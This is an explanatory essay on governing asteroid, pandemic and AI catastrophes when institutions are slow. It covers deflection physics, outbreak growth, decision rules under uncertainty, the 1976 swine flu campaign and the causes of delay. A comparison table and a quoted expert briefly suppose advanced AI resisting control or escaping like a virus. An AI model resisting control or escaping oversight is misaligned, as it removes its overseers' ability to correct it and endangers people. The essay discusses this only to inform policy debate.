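# Governing asteroid, pandemic and AI catastrophes when institutions respond slowly

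## The argument for prompt institutions and the terms it uses

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would seriously harm people worldwide. Standard examples are a large asteroid impact, a severe pandemic and a nuclear war, and many researchers now add advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Protection against such events falls mostly to governments, international bodies and companies, whose decisions tend to wait on budgets, negotiations and elections. Some writers argue that this delay is itself a danger, because an institution that needs ten years to reach the right decision offers no protection against a threat that arrives in two.

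Existential risk is a narrower term, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) classifies risks by scope (who would suffer, counting later generations) and severity. Existential risks are those with crushing effects on all or almost all future generations. Besides extinction, the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) counts a disaster that leaves survivors unable to rebuild society.

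An event can be enormous and still fall short of this. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, give a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions as their example of a global catastrophe. A Lancet commission on health threats made a similar distinction in October 2026. According to UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*, the commission named nuclear war and malicious use of AI as possible causes of extinction by 2100, but listed natural pandemics among the catastrophic threats.

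### The argument, step by step

The case for prompt institutions has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Some dangers threaten everyone.
2. No single state or company has enough reason, or enough power, to deal with them alone.
3. The time available to stop such a danger can be shorter than the time institutions usually take to respond.
4. Some of the losses are permanent.
5. The capacity to respond must therefore exist before the danger appears.

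The factual claim that some dangers threaten everyone is less strictly true than it sounds. A natural pandemic could reach anyone, but it probably could not kill everyone. The Global Priorities Project notes that researchers attribute only 31 of the 833 recorded plant and animal extinctions since 1500 to infectious disease, and a species as numerous and dispersed as ours is unlikely to die out this way.

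The claim about states and companies is also factual, and it combines a point about incentives with one about power. On incentives, the Global Priorities Project argues that reducing these risks is a global public good. Every country benefits whether or not it paid, so each tends to pay too little. One example is planetary defence, the work of detecting asteroids and comets that could hit Earth and of deflecting them or reducing the harm. Boslough (2019) reports a colleague's half-joke that 95% of the cost of NASA's programme is "foreign aid", because the United States has 5% of the world's people.

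The dangers differ a good deal in the power needed to prevent them. One strong country might deflect an asteroid alone, whereas preventing nuclear war takes most of the world's governments. AI looks closer to nuclear war in this respect. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* recounts that the AI company Anthropic dropped a pledge this year to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would leave the industry to less cautious rivals. The company has an interest in that argument, though the incentive it describes is real enough.

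Judging whether time will run out before institutions respond requires evidence from each case. Permanence is partly a matter of fact and partly of values. Clarke and Whittlestone recall the cluster of deaths that followed the unregulated spread of alternating-current power lines in New York in the late nineteenth century. A city can write rules after its first electrocutions and carry on, but nobody would be left to do so after an extinction. People disagree about how much worse that makes extinction than a disaster with a few survivors, which is a value judgement.

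The "must" in the conclusion depends on a further value judgement, that preventing these losses justifies the spending on preparation, the false alarms and the powers that officials might misuse. A person could accept every factual claim on the list and still reject that judgement.

### Response time, time available and the five stages

Response time is the time an institution needs to detect a danger, decide what to do and carry it out. Time available is the time between the first detectable sign of a danger and the last point at which action can still prevent catastrophe. Prevention works only if response time is shorter than time available.

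A response passes through five stages: detect, assess, decide, agree, act. Somebody notices a sign, such as a moving dot in telescope images or a cluster of odd pneumonias. Specialists work out what it is, how likely it is to do harm and how much. An official or a board with the authority to choose picks a course. Everyone whose consent or help the plan needs then has to agree, which may mean a parliament, a rival firm or a hundred foreign governments. After that, people launch the spacecraft, trace the contacts or switch off the system. Real cases loop back (a better measurement can reopen a decision) and some stages overlap, but as a rough sum:

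response time = detect + assess + decide + agree + act

An invented example shows why the argument emphasizes preparation. Suppose 24 months are available and the stages take 2, 3, 3, 6 and 8 months. The response takes 22 months and succeeds with two to spare. Now suppose that nobody has built the spacecraft, or that no law lets an official order the measure, and that fixing this takes another 12 months. The response then finishes ten months late, even though the same people work just as hard. Work completed before the first sign of the threat would not use any of the 24 months.

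People can also lengthen the time available to respond, either by using better telescopes to detect an asteroid years earlier or by slowing the danger itself. If prevention and response both fail, people have to rely on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover.

A related but distinct idea is the pacing problem, the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Clarke and Whittlestone trace it to several causes, including that developers know more than their regulators and can pay better salaries. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), a UN News report on a two-day governance summit in Geneva in July, described AI as "evolving faster than the rules meant to contain it".

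The pacing problem is chronic, and a country can live with it for decades without a catastrophe. A short time available is an acute problem that can arise even when technology has not outpaced the law, as when an asteroid is first seen a month before impact.

### Why asteroids, pandemics and AI belong together

The argument depends on three features that asteroid, pandemic and AI catastrophes share. Each could harm people everywhere, might leave too little time to respond without preparation, and at the extreme might do irreparable damage. They are otherwise quite different.

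| | Asteroid | Pandemic | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Natural | Natural or engineered | Human-made |
| Record of past frequency | Good enough for estimates | Fair for natural outbreaks, almost none for engineered ones | None |
| Reaction to countermeasures | None | Pathogens evolve and people change their behaviour | Developers adapt to rules, and future systems might resist control |
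| Course over time | One calculable deadline | Growth from case to case | Continuous growth in capability, with no known deadline |

Asteroids are a natural risk, and technology helps defend against them, since detection needs telescopes and deflection needs spacecraft. Technology can both worsen pandemics and help defend against them. Very lethal natural pathogens tend to kill their hosts before spreading, which favours milder strains, but the Global Priorities Project warns that biotechnology may let people design pathogens that escape this trade-off. AI could make such design easier, as Clarke and Whittlestone point out, so pandemic and AI risks are not independent. In the Lancet commission's AI scenario, extinction comes largely through biological weapons.

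The difference in frequency matters when ranking these dangers. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, and Bostrom infers that they are unlikely to cause human extinction in the next hundred. New technologies have no such record, and expert opinion is a poor substitute for one. In September 2026 Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, quoted the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who compared an escaped AI with an escaped virus killing millions and said, "The worry is the virus." In the same month Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans at more than 10% over the next decade. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific". His objection to the method has merit, but a risk can be large even if no one has measured it.

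The last row of the table is the most relevant to speed. Astronomers who know an asteroid's orbit can work back from the impact date to the last useful launch date. A growing outbreak has no single cut-off, but each week of delay adds to the work of containing it. Nobody knows when AI would pass a point of no return, or whether there is one. In the extreme case, a technological singularity, AI would improve so fast that people could no longer predict or direct what follows, and the time available might shrink while institutions were still assessing the first signs.

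### From Posner's sums to the warnings about AI

The American judge Richard Posner made an early and unusually concrete version of the case in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *The Big One*, a long review of the book by Parson (2007), lists the dangers Posner examined: asteroid impacts, a runaway chain reaction in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. Posner argued that all deserved more thought and a greater response than they were getting, and that cost-benefit analysis could show how much.

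In his asteroid calculation, as the magazine Reason reported it, an average American will pay about $70 a year for protection against a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, which values a life at $7 million. The risk of death by asteroid is smaller, so she should be willing to pay about $3.50 a year (which implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million), or about $1 billion a year across 280 million Americans. Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid* estimated that the US actually spent about $4 million a year on detection, about 1/250 of that amount.

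This result is hard to reconcile with the premise that no single state has enough reason to act. Posner counted only what Americans would pay to protect themselves. If his figures are roughly right, American self-interest alone justified spending far more than the government did, so the temptation to let other countries pay cannot fully explain the shortfall.

The sum rests on a simple rule that spending on prevention should equal the cost of the disaster times its probability. The rule sets budgets too high, because spending the full amount makes sense only if it removes the whole risk, and a telescope alone cannot stop an asteroid. It also depends on numbers that nobody has. According to Reason, Posner put the cost of a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, made up of $700 trillion for the lives and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government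 was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. Under the rule, that is the right amount if the yearly probability of an attack is 1 in 500,000 and far too little if it is 1 in 5,000, and nobody knows which figure is closer.

Economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck have since identified a deeper problem with pricing one catastrophe at a time. In work summarised by the American Economic Association, they argue that governments should weigh all possible catastrophes together, because each is a background risk that affects which other risks are worth taking. A libertarian critic objected instead to Posner's remedies, complaining in a hostile Mises Daily review that his answer to every danger was more government, including more money for NASA and a federal agency to vet hazardous experiments. The critic also noted Posner's unease about "superintelligent robots", which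 were not on his main list in 2004.

Bostrom started from the future that an existential catastrophe would destroy, rather than from what living people would pay, as Posner did. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it could hold about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length, more than a million times the number of people alive today. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. This led him to a rule of thumb he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

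Bostrom stated his assumptions that the value of lives can be added together and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who gives little weight to people not yet born will reject the figure of 10<sup>16</sup> but can still accept Posner's billion dollars a year, so the case for preparing does not depend on Bostrom's ethics.

His point about error is useful on either view. Suppose a study puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the study is seriously flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the study's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the study is wrong. Bostrom's argument is about priority, and it supports the need for fast institutions only where the time available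 is short.

AI went from a marginal topic in this literature to a central one in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed it, including the heads of leading American AI companies. The statement proposed no policy and gave no probability or date. The signatures are good evidence that people close to the technology were willing to endorse the comparison publicly, though they are weak evidence that it is correct. Prothom Alo reports that some sceptics think frightening warnings make AI look powerful and attract investors, while others think they distract from job losses and discrimination.

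The Elders, a group of former political leaders, took up the statement in *Elders urge global co-operation to manage risks and share benefits of AI*, arguing that the industry could not regulate itself. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the group published a call by Mary Robinson, then its chair and a former president of Ireland, for "binding, globally agreed regulations" in place of voluntary agreements between companies and a few states. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, an opinion article in TIME by Robinson and Üzümcü (September 2026), argues from precedent that the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI.

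Those precedents are evidence that rival states can reach agreement on a shared danger, but how long agreement takes is a separate question. Binding rules that every country accepts make the response depend heavily on the stage where the most parties have to consent. Against a fast-moving danger, such rules help only if governments agree on them before the first signs appear.

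## What a delay costs and when an uncertain warning justifies action

Delays usually do harm long before the deadline, because the task grows while people wait. Infections multiply, and an asteroid needs a harder push the later people deflect it. The condition that response time must be shorter than time available misses this if read literally, because it treats a delay as harmless until the deadline and fatal after it.

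### Three delays in numbers

If an outbreak doubles every 10 days, a 30-day delay multiplies the number of current cases by 8. A health department that could have started with 100 patients, each with 20 contacts to trace, now has 800 patients and 16,000 contacts. If control measures then halve the cases every 10 days, getting back to 100 takes another 30 days, so the delay adds about a month of restrictions.

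The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If cases double every 5 days instead of every 10, the same delay multiplies them by 64. Growth is this steady only early in an outbreak, before immunity and caution slow it, so the formula exaggerates the effect of later delays. With influenza, the early period can be short. *The Swine Flu Program* (Staats, 1977), a report to Congress by the head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), the US government's auditor, says that the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each reached all major areas of the world less than six months after scientists first isolated the new strain.

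For an asteroid, the cost of delay is the size of the push. The relevant quantity is the lead time, the time between the push and the predicted impact. If the orbit is nearly circular and the push is along the direction of travel, then roughly

displacement = 3 × change in velocity × lead time

Most of this derivation is in *Painting Asteroids for Planetary Defense* (2021). If a push lengthens the orbital period P by a small fraction α, then over a time T the asteroid falls behind its original schedule by a distance of about 2πaαT/P, where a is the radius of the orbit. Since 2πa/P is the orbital speed v, this distance is αvT. A push that raises the speed by Δv also enlarges the orbit by the fraction 2Δv/v. The period is proportional to the radius to the power 3/2, so it lengthens by the fraction 3Δv/v. Substituting this for α gives a lag of 3ΔvT, so, oddly, speeding up an asteroid makes it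 arrive late.

An asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth has to shift by about one Earth radius, 6,400 km, to miss. That takes a change in velocity of about 0.7 cm/s if made ten years before impact, and about 7 cm/s if made one year before.

Some papers leave out the factor of 3. *Utilization of H-reversal Trajectory of Solar Sail for Asteroid Deflection* (2011) multiplies velocity change by lead time alone, as if the asteroid drifted in a straight line. That is reasonable for a push shortly before impact, but it understates the effect of a push several orbits earlier. The paper calculates that a 140 kg solar sail (a spacecraft propelled by sunlight), hitting an asteroid at 90 km/s with 20 years of lead time, would shift it by about 140 km. With the factor of 3, the shift is about 420 km, still far less than the Earth's radius.

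Lead time begins when the spacecraft arrives, which may be years after astronomers sound the alarm. *The Deflector Selector* (2018), which simulates attempts to deflect many different objects, therefore allows for travel time, and this varies in a complicated way with each object's orbit. Suppose astronomers give ten years' warning:

| Years from first sighting to push | Lead time left | Velocity change needed |
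|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 years | 0.75 cm/s |
| 5 | 5 years | 1.35 cm/s |
| 9 | 1 year | 6.7 cm/s |

Extending the delay from one year to five adds 0.6 cm/s to the required change in the asteroid's velocity, and extending it from five to nine adds more than 5 cm/s. Early delays add little, which may partly explain why people allow them.

Even a very weak method can help with enough lead time. Painting a 50-metre asteroid, so that sunlight pushes on it differently, would move it about 1,000 km in 30 years and 3,000 km in a century, according to *Painting Asteroids for Planetary Defense*. If the asteroid were heading for the Earth's centre, it would have to be painted 200 to 300 years ahead to miss completely.

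The effort needed to prevent an impact can also increase suddenly. An asteroid that passes close to Earth may go through a "keyhole", a small region of space in which Earth's gravity bends its path so that it returns and hits years later. Nudging the asteroid out of the keyhole beforehand is much easier than moving it by an Earth radius afterwards. Researchers once worried about this for the asteroid Apophis, which will pass Earth in 2029 and might have returned to hit in 2036. *Threat Mitigation*, a 2006 paper, put the necessary velocity change at about 5 cm/s after the 2029 pass and as little as 0.00005 cm/s well before it, a 100,000-fold difference. Astronomers have since ruled out an Apophis impact for at least a century, but the example shows that a response can begin years before an impact and still be too late for the much easier deflection.

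For AI, the relevant delay is the time it takes to make a law. One common measure of AI progress is the length of task a system can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The testing organisation METR found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and some estimates from 2026 put the doubling time nearer four months. If a law takes three years to pass, task length would grow about 35-fold in that time at the slower rate (about five doublings) and 512-fold at the faster rate (nine doublings). If drafting starts when AI can manage one-hour tasks, the law would take effect when AI can manage tasks that take a person about a week at the slower rate, or about three months at the faster rate.

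The length of the tasks an AI system can complete does not measure how dangerous it is. A system that can do three months of bookkeeping may threaten nobody, while a much shorter task, such as breaking into a poorly defended computer, could do real harm. The danger also depends on what the system can reach, who is using it and whether its developers can stop it. The trend toward longer tasks might also slow.

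The calculation shows how much the timing condition depends on the growth rate. Suppose lawmakers knew that 512-hour tasks were the point of no return. Starting from one-hour tasks, they would have 63 months at the slower rate and 36 at the faster one. A law that took three years would arrive with more than two years to spare at the slower rate, but on the last day at the faster one. In reality, nobody knows of such a point, so nobody can say whether three years is too long.

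### Acting on a warning that may be false

All of this favours speed, but early warnings are often wrong and acting on them costs money and sometimes lives. A simple rule for deciding is to act when

probability × loss × share of the loss averted > cost of acting

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $1 trillion, a $1 billion measure that would avert half of the loss has an expected benefit of 0.01 × $1 trillion × 0.5, or $5 billion. The measure is worthwhile because this is five times its cost. Posner's rule, which omitted the share of the loss averted, would justify spending up to $10 billion.

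A government that follows the rule will usually look foolish. On average, 99 of 100 such warnings will be false alarms. The government will have spent $100 billion responding to all 100 and averted a $500 billion loss in the one real case. A false alarm is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision. To show that officials made a mistake, a critic has to argue that, given what officials knew at the time, the probability was too low or the measure was too expensive or ineffective.

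Now suppose that some experts put the probability at 1% and others at 0.01%. At the lower probability, the expected benefit is only $50 million, and the measure costs 20 times that. The two camps can therefore disagree about whether the measure is worthwhile even if they agree about everything else.

Dividing the $1 billion cost by the $500 billion loss averted gives a break-even probability of 0.2%. The experts only need to agree on whether the probability is above or below that. A dispute over whether the risk was 0.5% or 50% would have been just as wide, but it wouldn't have changed the decision because both figures are above 0.2%. Cheaper measures can be justified despite wider disagreement. A $20 million study that made it possible to avert half of the loss would be worth funding even at a probability of 0.01%, which suggests starting with inexpensive steps when the probability is in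 doubt.

The rule works poorly for extinction. If the loss includes Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, almost any probability above zero justifies almost any expense on every proposal that claims to reduce the risk, so the rule doesn't help anyone choose between them. It works best when the loss is large but finite and somebody has at least a rough idea of the odds.

### The value of waiting for information

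So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting, but often a government can also wait, learn more and decide later. With the same figures, acting now is worth $5 billion minus $1 billion, or $4 billion. If scientists will know for certain within a year whether the threat is real, and the measure would work just as well then, waiting is worth 1% of ($500 billion − $1 billion), or $4.99 billion, because the government pays only in the one case in 100 where the threat is real.

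If a delayed measure would avert only a tenth of the loss, however, waiting is worth just $0.99 billion and the government should act now. The two options are worth the same when late action still averts about 40% of the loss. Whether to wait therefore depends largely on how quickly the measure loses its effect, which is why an outbreak's growth rate and an asteroid's lead time matter.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the general theory in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, were writing about damage to the environment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the model with a tract of land that its owner can preserve or develop in either of two periods. Development is permanent. Nobody knows at first how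 much the land will be worth in each state in the second period, but the owner finds out when that period begins. The value of waiting is

E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

where E means the average over all the possible outcomes. The first term is what the owner can expect by choosing after the news arrives, and the second is what she can expect by choosing before it. The difference is never negative, since she can always ignore the news.

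A made-up example shows how this can reverse a decision. Developing land now earns 2 this year, and preserving it earns nothing. Next year the preserved land will be worth 5, and the developed land either 12 or 0 with equal chance, so 6 on average. An owner who overlooks that she will know more next year expects 2 + 6 = 8 from developing now and 6 from developing next year, so she develops now. But if she waits, she can develop in the good case and get 12, or preserve in the bad case and get 5. That averages 8.5, which is more than 8.

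Fisher notes that this value exists even for someone indifferent to risk, and shows that it is mathematically the same as the value that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck assign to a firm's option to postpone an investment. It exists only if waiting brings information that the decision maker can still use. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original model also assumes that this information arrives with time whatever the owner decides.

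Astronomers can keep refining their estimate of an asteroid's orbit whether or not a government has ordered a spacecraft. Learning about AI depends more on whether development continues, because some evidence about dangerous systems comes only from building and testing them. Researchers could still learn during a halt, for example by developing better ways to test existing systems. The value of a pause depends partly on how much they could learn this way and how much they would need further development to find out.

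In the land example, building is the irreversible step, so uncertainty is a reason to wait. With a catastrophe, doing nothing may have the irreversible result, while people can relax early controls if the danger proves harmless. The same mathematics then favours early action.

Irreversibility doesn't always favour acting early. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, points out that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, as when a government buys equipment that has only one use. If it builds a spacecraft for one asteroid and the asteroid misses, most of the money can't be recovered. Many real decisions involve both permanent harm, which is a reason to act early, and a permanent remedy, which is a reason to wait. Sometimes officials can separate them by taking the reversible part of the action first. For example, they can store a vaccine while they decide whether to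 give it to 40 million people, which can't be undone.

### The precautionary principle

People who distrust these calculations often turn to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a harm does not excuse inaction. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes a strong version, in which whoever creates a potential risk bears the burden of proof and regulators must step in even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

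Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything. Regulating and declining to regulate both create risks, so a person who applies the principle consistently can do neither. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he adds that the principle seems to give guidance only because people ignore some of the risks. For example, someone who wants to ban a new drug as a precaution may be thinking of its side effects but not of the patients who will die without it.

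This is a good argument against the strong version but a much weaker one against the mild version, which asks for cost-effective measures and so already requires some weighing of costs and benefits. Sunstein also accepts, in *Paralyzing Principle*, that it can make sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster.

*The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein, 2005) proposes balancing costs against benefits instead. But this requires a probability, and people dispute the probabilities of the dangers that worry them most. Precaution retains some appeal as a way to break ties in such cases. If the odds are unknown and only one of two possible mistakes can be corrected, it seems sensible to risk that one. Even this rule requires considering the dangers of the precaution itself, which the United States learned about at considerable expense in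 1976.

### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In early February 1976, New Jersey health officials sent virus samples from sick army recruits at Fort Dix to the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC). By 12 February, tests had identified a new flu strain resembling the 1918 virus, which had killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests later indicated that the new strain had spread between people and infected more than 200 recruits.

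The CDC's director, David Sencer, recommended vaccinating the whole country. Thirty years later, he and a colleague defended the decision in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). They explained that it seemed urgent because manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the year's production. Breeders normally slaughtered the roosters at that point, and if they did, production could not restart for months. Sencer argued in his memo of 13 March that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". This is close to the rule for acting under uncertainty, but it leaves out the probability of a pandemic.

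President Gerald Ford announced the programme that month and on 15 April signed a bill providing $135 million. It then stalled because manufacturers would not release vaccine without insurance against lawsuits, which insurers refused to provide. In August, after an unrelated outbreak of Legionnaires' disease frightened Congress into acting, it let people file claims against the government instead of the manufacturers. Vaccinations began on 1 October, rather than in July as officials had planned. Staats blamed the liability dispute for most of that delay and found that by October there was enough vaccine for only about 12% of the population.

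Seven and a half months passed between identifying the virus and giving the first injections, although people remember the campaign as a rush. The scientific and political decisions took about two months. Most of the remaining time went on production, trials and the argument over who would pay if something went wrong. If the strain had spread as quickly as those of 1957 and 1968, it would have reached every major region before the vaccine was ready. Officials were hoping for a summer lull like the one in 1918, when widespread outbreaks came months after the first cases.

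No pandemic came. Between 1 October and 16 December more than 40 million civilians received the vaccine, about twice as many as in any previous flu season. In November, doctors in Minnesota and Alabama began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, an often paralysing and occasionally fatal nerve disorder, in vaccinated people. On 16 December the government suspended the programme, and mass vaccination never resumed.

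*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), the government's official review, reports early estimates that vaccination made Guillain-Barré syndrome 11 times as likely. The absolute risk was still small, at about 1 in 105,000, with a risk of death of 1 in 2 million. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a later estimate of a 7.6-fold increase, or about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. Among 40 million vaccinated people, these rates imply about 400 extra cases and 20 deaths. A National Academies committee later concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link in adults.

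The campaign's financial cost is less clear. In *The Swine Flu Program*, Ahart (1977) told a congressional subcommittee that the CDC had reported spending $103 million, but that the total might far exceed the $135 million budget. The GAO reported that by December 1978 people had filed more than 3,300 claims for compensation, seeking about $3.2 billion. The government had by then paid 11 other claims, totaling about $36,600.

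On a rough calculation of deaths alone, Sencer's judgement looks better than the programme's reputation suggests. Vaccinating 200 million people, at a fatal risk of 1 in 2 million, would kill about 100. The 1957 pandemic caused about 70,000 excess deaths in the United States. If vaccination could have averted half of a similar toll, it would be expected to save more lives than it took at any pandemic probability above about 0.3%. Officials did not know about the Guillain-Barré risk in March, but vaccination would probably still have been justified if they had.

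But that comparison is between vaccinating everyone and doing nothing. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the real error was combining two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturing the vaccine was urgent because of the eggs, but injecting it could have waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. In March, one member of the government's advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine.

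They also criticised specialists for being overconfident in theories based on little evidence, and found that nobody had prepared to reconsider. The second failing became obvious in July, when Ford asked whether anything had changed. His health officials said a pandemic was still possible but its probability was "unknown". Most specialists thought the odds were falling after months without a new case, but the officials' answer did not reflect this, and Ford pressed on. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted advisers to put numbers on their beliefs or, failing that, to state in advance what evidence would make them change course. Staats similarly called for fixed points at which officials would formally reassess such a programme.

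Sencer and Millar reply that if the government had waited for the virus to appear elsewhere, the virus would have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. They conclude that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact. Sencer had lost his job over the affair, which is a reason to read his defence with some care, but their point about speed is serious.

The disagreement depends on how quickly health workers could have used a stockpile. Some sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that, given the vaccine, they could have planned and completed the vaccinations within two months. That would have required more than 20 million injections a week nationally, and the campaign never gave more than 6.4 million in a week. Demand would surely have been higher during a pandemic, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the officials. Staats could not determine whether the states would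 be ready for a future campaign. Stockpiling with a trigger looks like the better plan on the evidence available in 1976, but only if officials had also tested that they could distribute the vaccine in time.

The false alarm also damaged the government's credibility, a loss that appears in none of the budgets. When the government proposed a much smaller flu programme in 1978, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". Neustadt and Fineberg guessed that the effect on the general public was small, though they admitted nobody had good information about it.

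## Why institutions respond slowly

The 1976 vaccination campaign started late even though everyone involved took the danger seriously. Slow responses have several causes, and their importance differs greatly between asteroids, pandemics and AI.

### Knowledge and procedure

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described one cause of slow responses in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

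For example, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1928 to replace the toxic gases in early refrigerators, and CFCs looked like a safety improvement at the time. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy ozone, the gas that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. By then manufacturers were using CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans, air conditioners and foam.

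The dilemma causes delay early on, when officials have too little evidence to justify a rule, and again later, when they have to overcome opposition from everyone who would lose by it. The evidence for this is mostly case histories, and it's easy to pick technologies that turned out badly. The dilemma is also less severe if people can keep revising their decisions. Collingridge himself recommended developing technology in small steps and keeping it flexible so that people could correct mistakes easily, which is sensible when the mistakes are ones people survive.

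Regulators may also lack information that others already have. Clarke and Whittlestone count developers' superior knowledge among the causes of the pacing problem. They add that technology firms lobby to keep subsidies, tax loopholes and other arrangements that benefit them, which slows policy changes, especially experimental ones. The lack of information affects AI most, since a company can test a new model for months before any outsider sees it. It affects outbreaks less, though a government may know about the first patients before foreign health officials do. It hardly affects asteroids, because astronomers routinely share their observations.

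Even well-informed governments have to follow procedures. Officials draft a law, consult the people it affects, negotiate amendments and win votes, and then often give firms a year or more to comply. An international agreement also needs each state's formal consent, called ratification, which usually involves its parliament. In 2011, the law professor Gary Marchant and his colleagues devoted a book to the resulting gap between technology and law, known as the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites the book and describes the pacing problem as structural, meaning that it comes from how legal institutions work and would persist even if every official were competent.

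The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force, and governments took nearly three and a half years to agree on the text of the Pandemic Agreement.

The number of parties who have to agree can matter more than the number of steps. Suppose each of 50 countries has a 95% chance of accepting a proposed treaty. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 accept is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, whereas the chance that at least two-thirds accept is almost 100%. Real negotiators bargain and copy one another, so the true figures would be less extreme. Still, a single reluctant country can hold up an agreement that requires unanimity. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, still hasn't taken effect thirty years later because 44 specific states must all ratify it first.

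Procedure does the most damage where many parties must consent, as with outbreaks and perhaps AI. It need not delay an asteroid mission much if one country has the rocket, the money and the will to launch it.

### Votes and attention

Politicians have to spend money on protection years before anyone benefits, and they may get no votes for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this using data from about 3,100 counties for the American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The data covered the vote share of the president's party, the damage from natural disasters, and federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They separated relief spending, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness spending, such as flood defences.

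Their regression had a separate term for each county and each election year, so it compared each county with itself over time after removing national swings. It also controlled for disaster damage and the party's previous vote in the county. They measured relief spending as the natural logarithm of one plus dollars per person. The coefficient on relief was 0.454, with a standard error of 0.133. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person would therefore gain the president's party about 0.77 percentage points (0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2)). By their estimate, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

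The coefficient for preparedness was −0.136 with a standard error of 0.104, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the top of the 95% confidence interval, about 0.07, is less than a sixth of the figure for relief.

Yet the preparedness spending seems to have worked. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage in the next election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These figures are often repeated without their uncertainty. The standard error implies a range of about $1.60 to $13 for the first, but even the low end is a decent return. Over the same period, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

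The study gives only limited support to the usual explanation that voters are short-sighted. Spending just before an election had about the same effect as spending over the previous three years. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but not communal relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters undervalue preparation or simply prefer payments to individuals.

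Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that election results can't show what voters think of spending they never heard about. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Prevention stayed well ahead after people had read arguments for both sides. The sample was not random, and respondents' answers had no consequences for them. Their finding that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as others is harder to dismiss.

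These findings are compatible, because people can favour flood defences in principle and still not notice which president paid for them, especially if no flood comes. Politicians may also misjudge the public. A survey experiment, *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found that Americans were as interested in preparedness as in relief. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short advises officials to invest more and explain to voters what losses the money would prevent.

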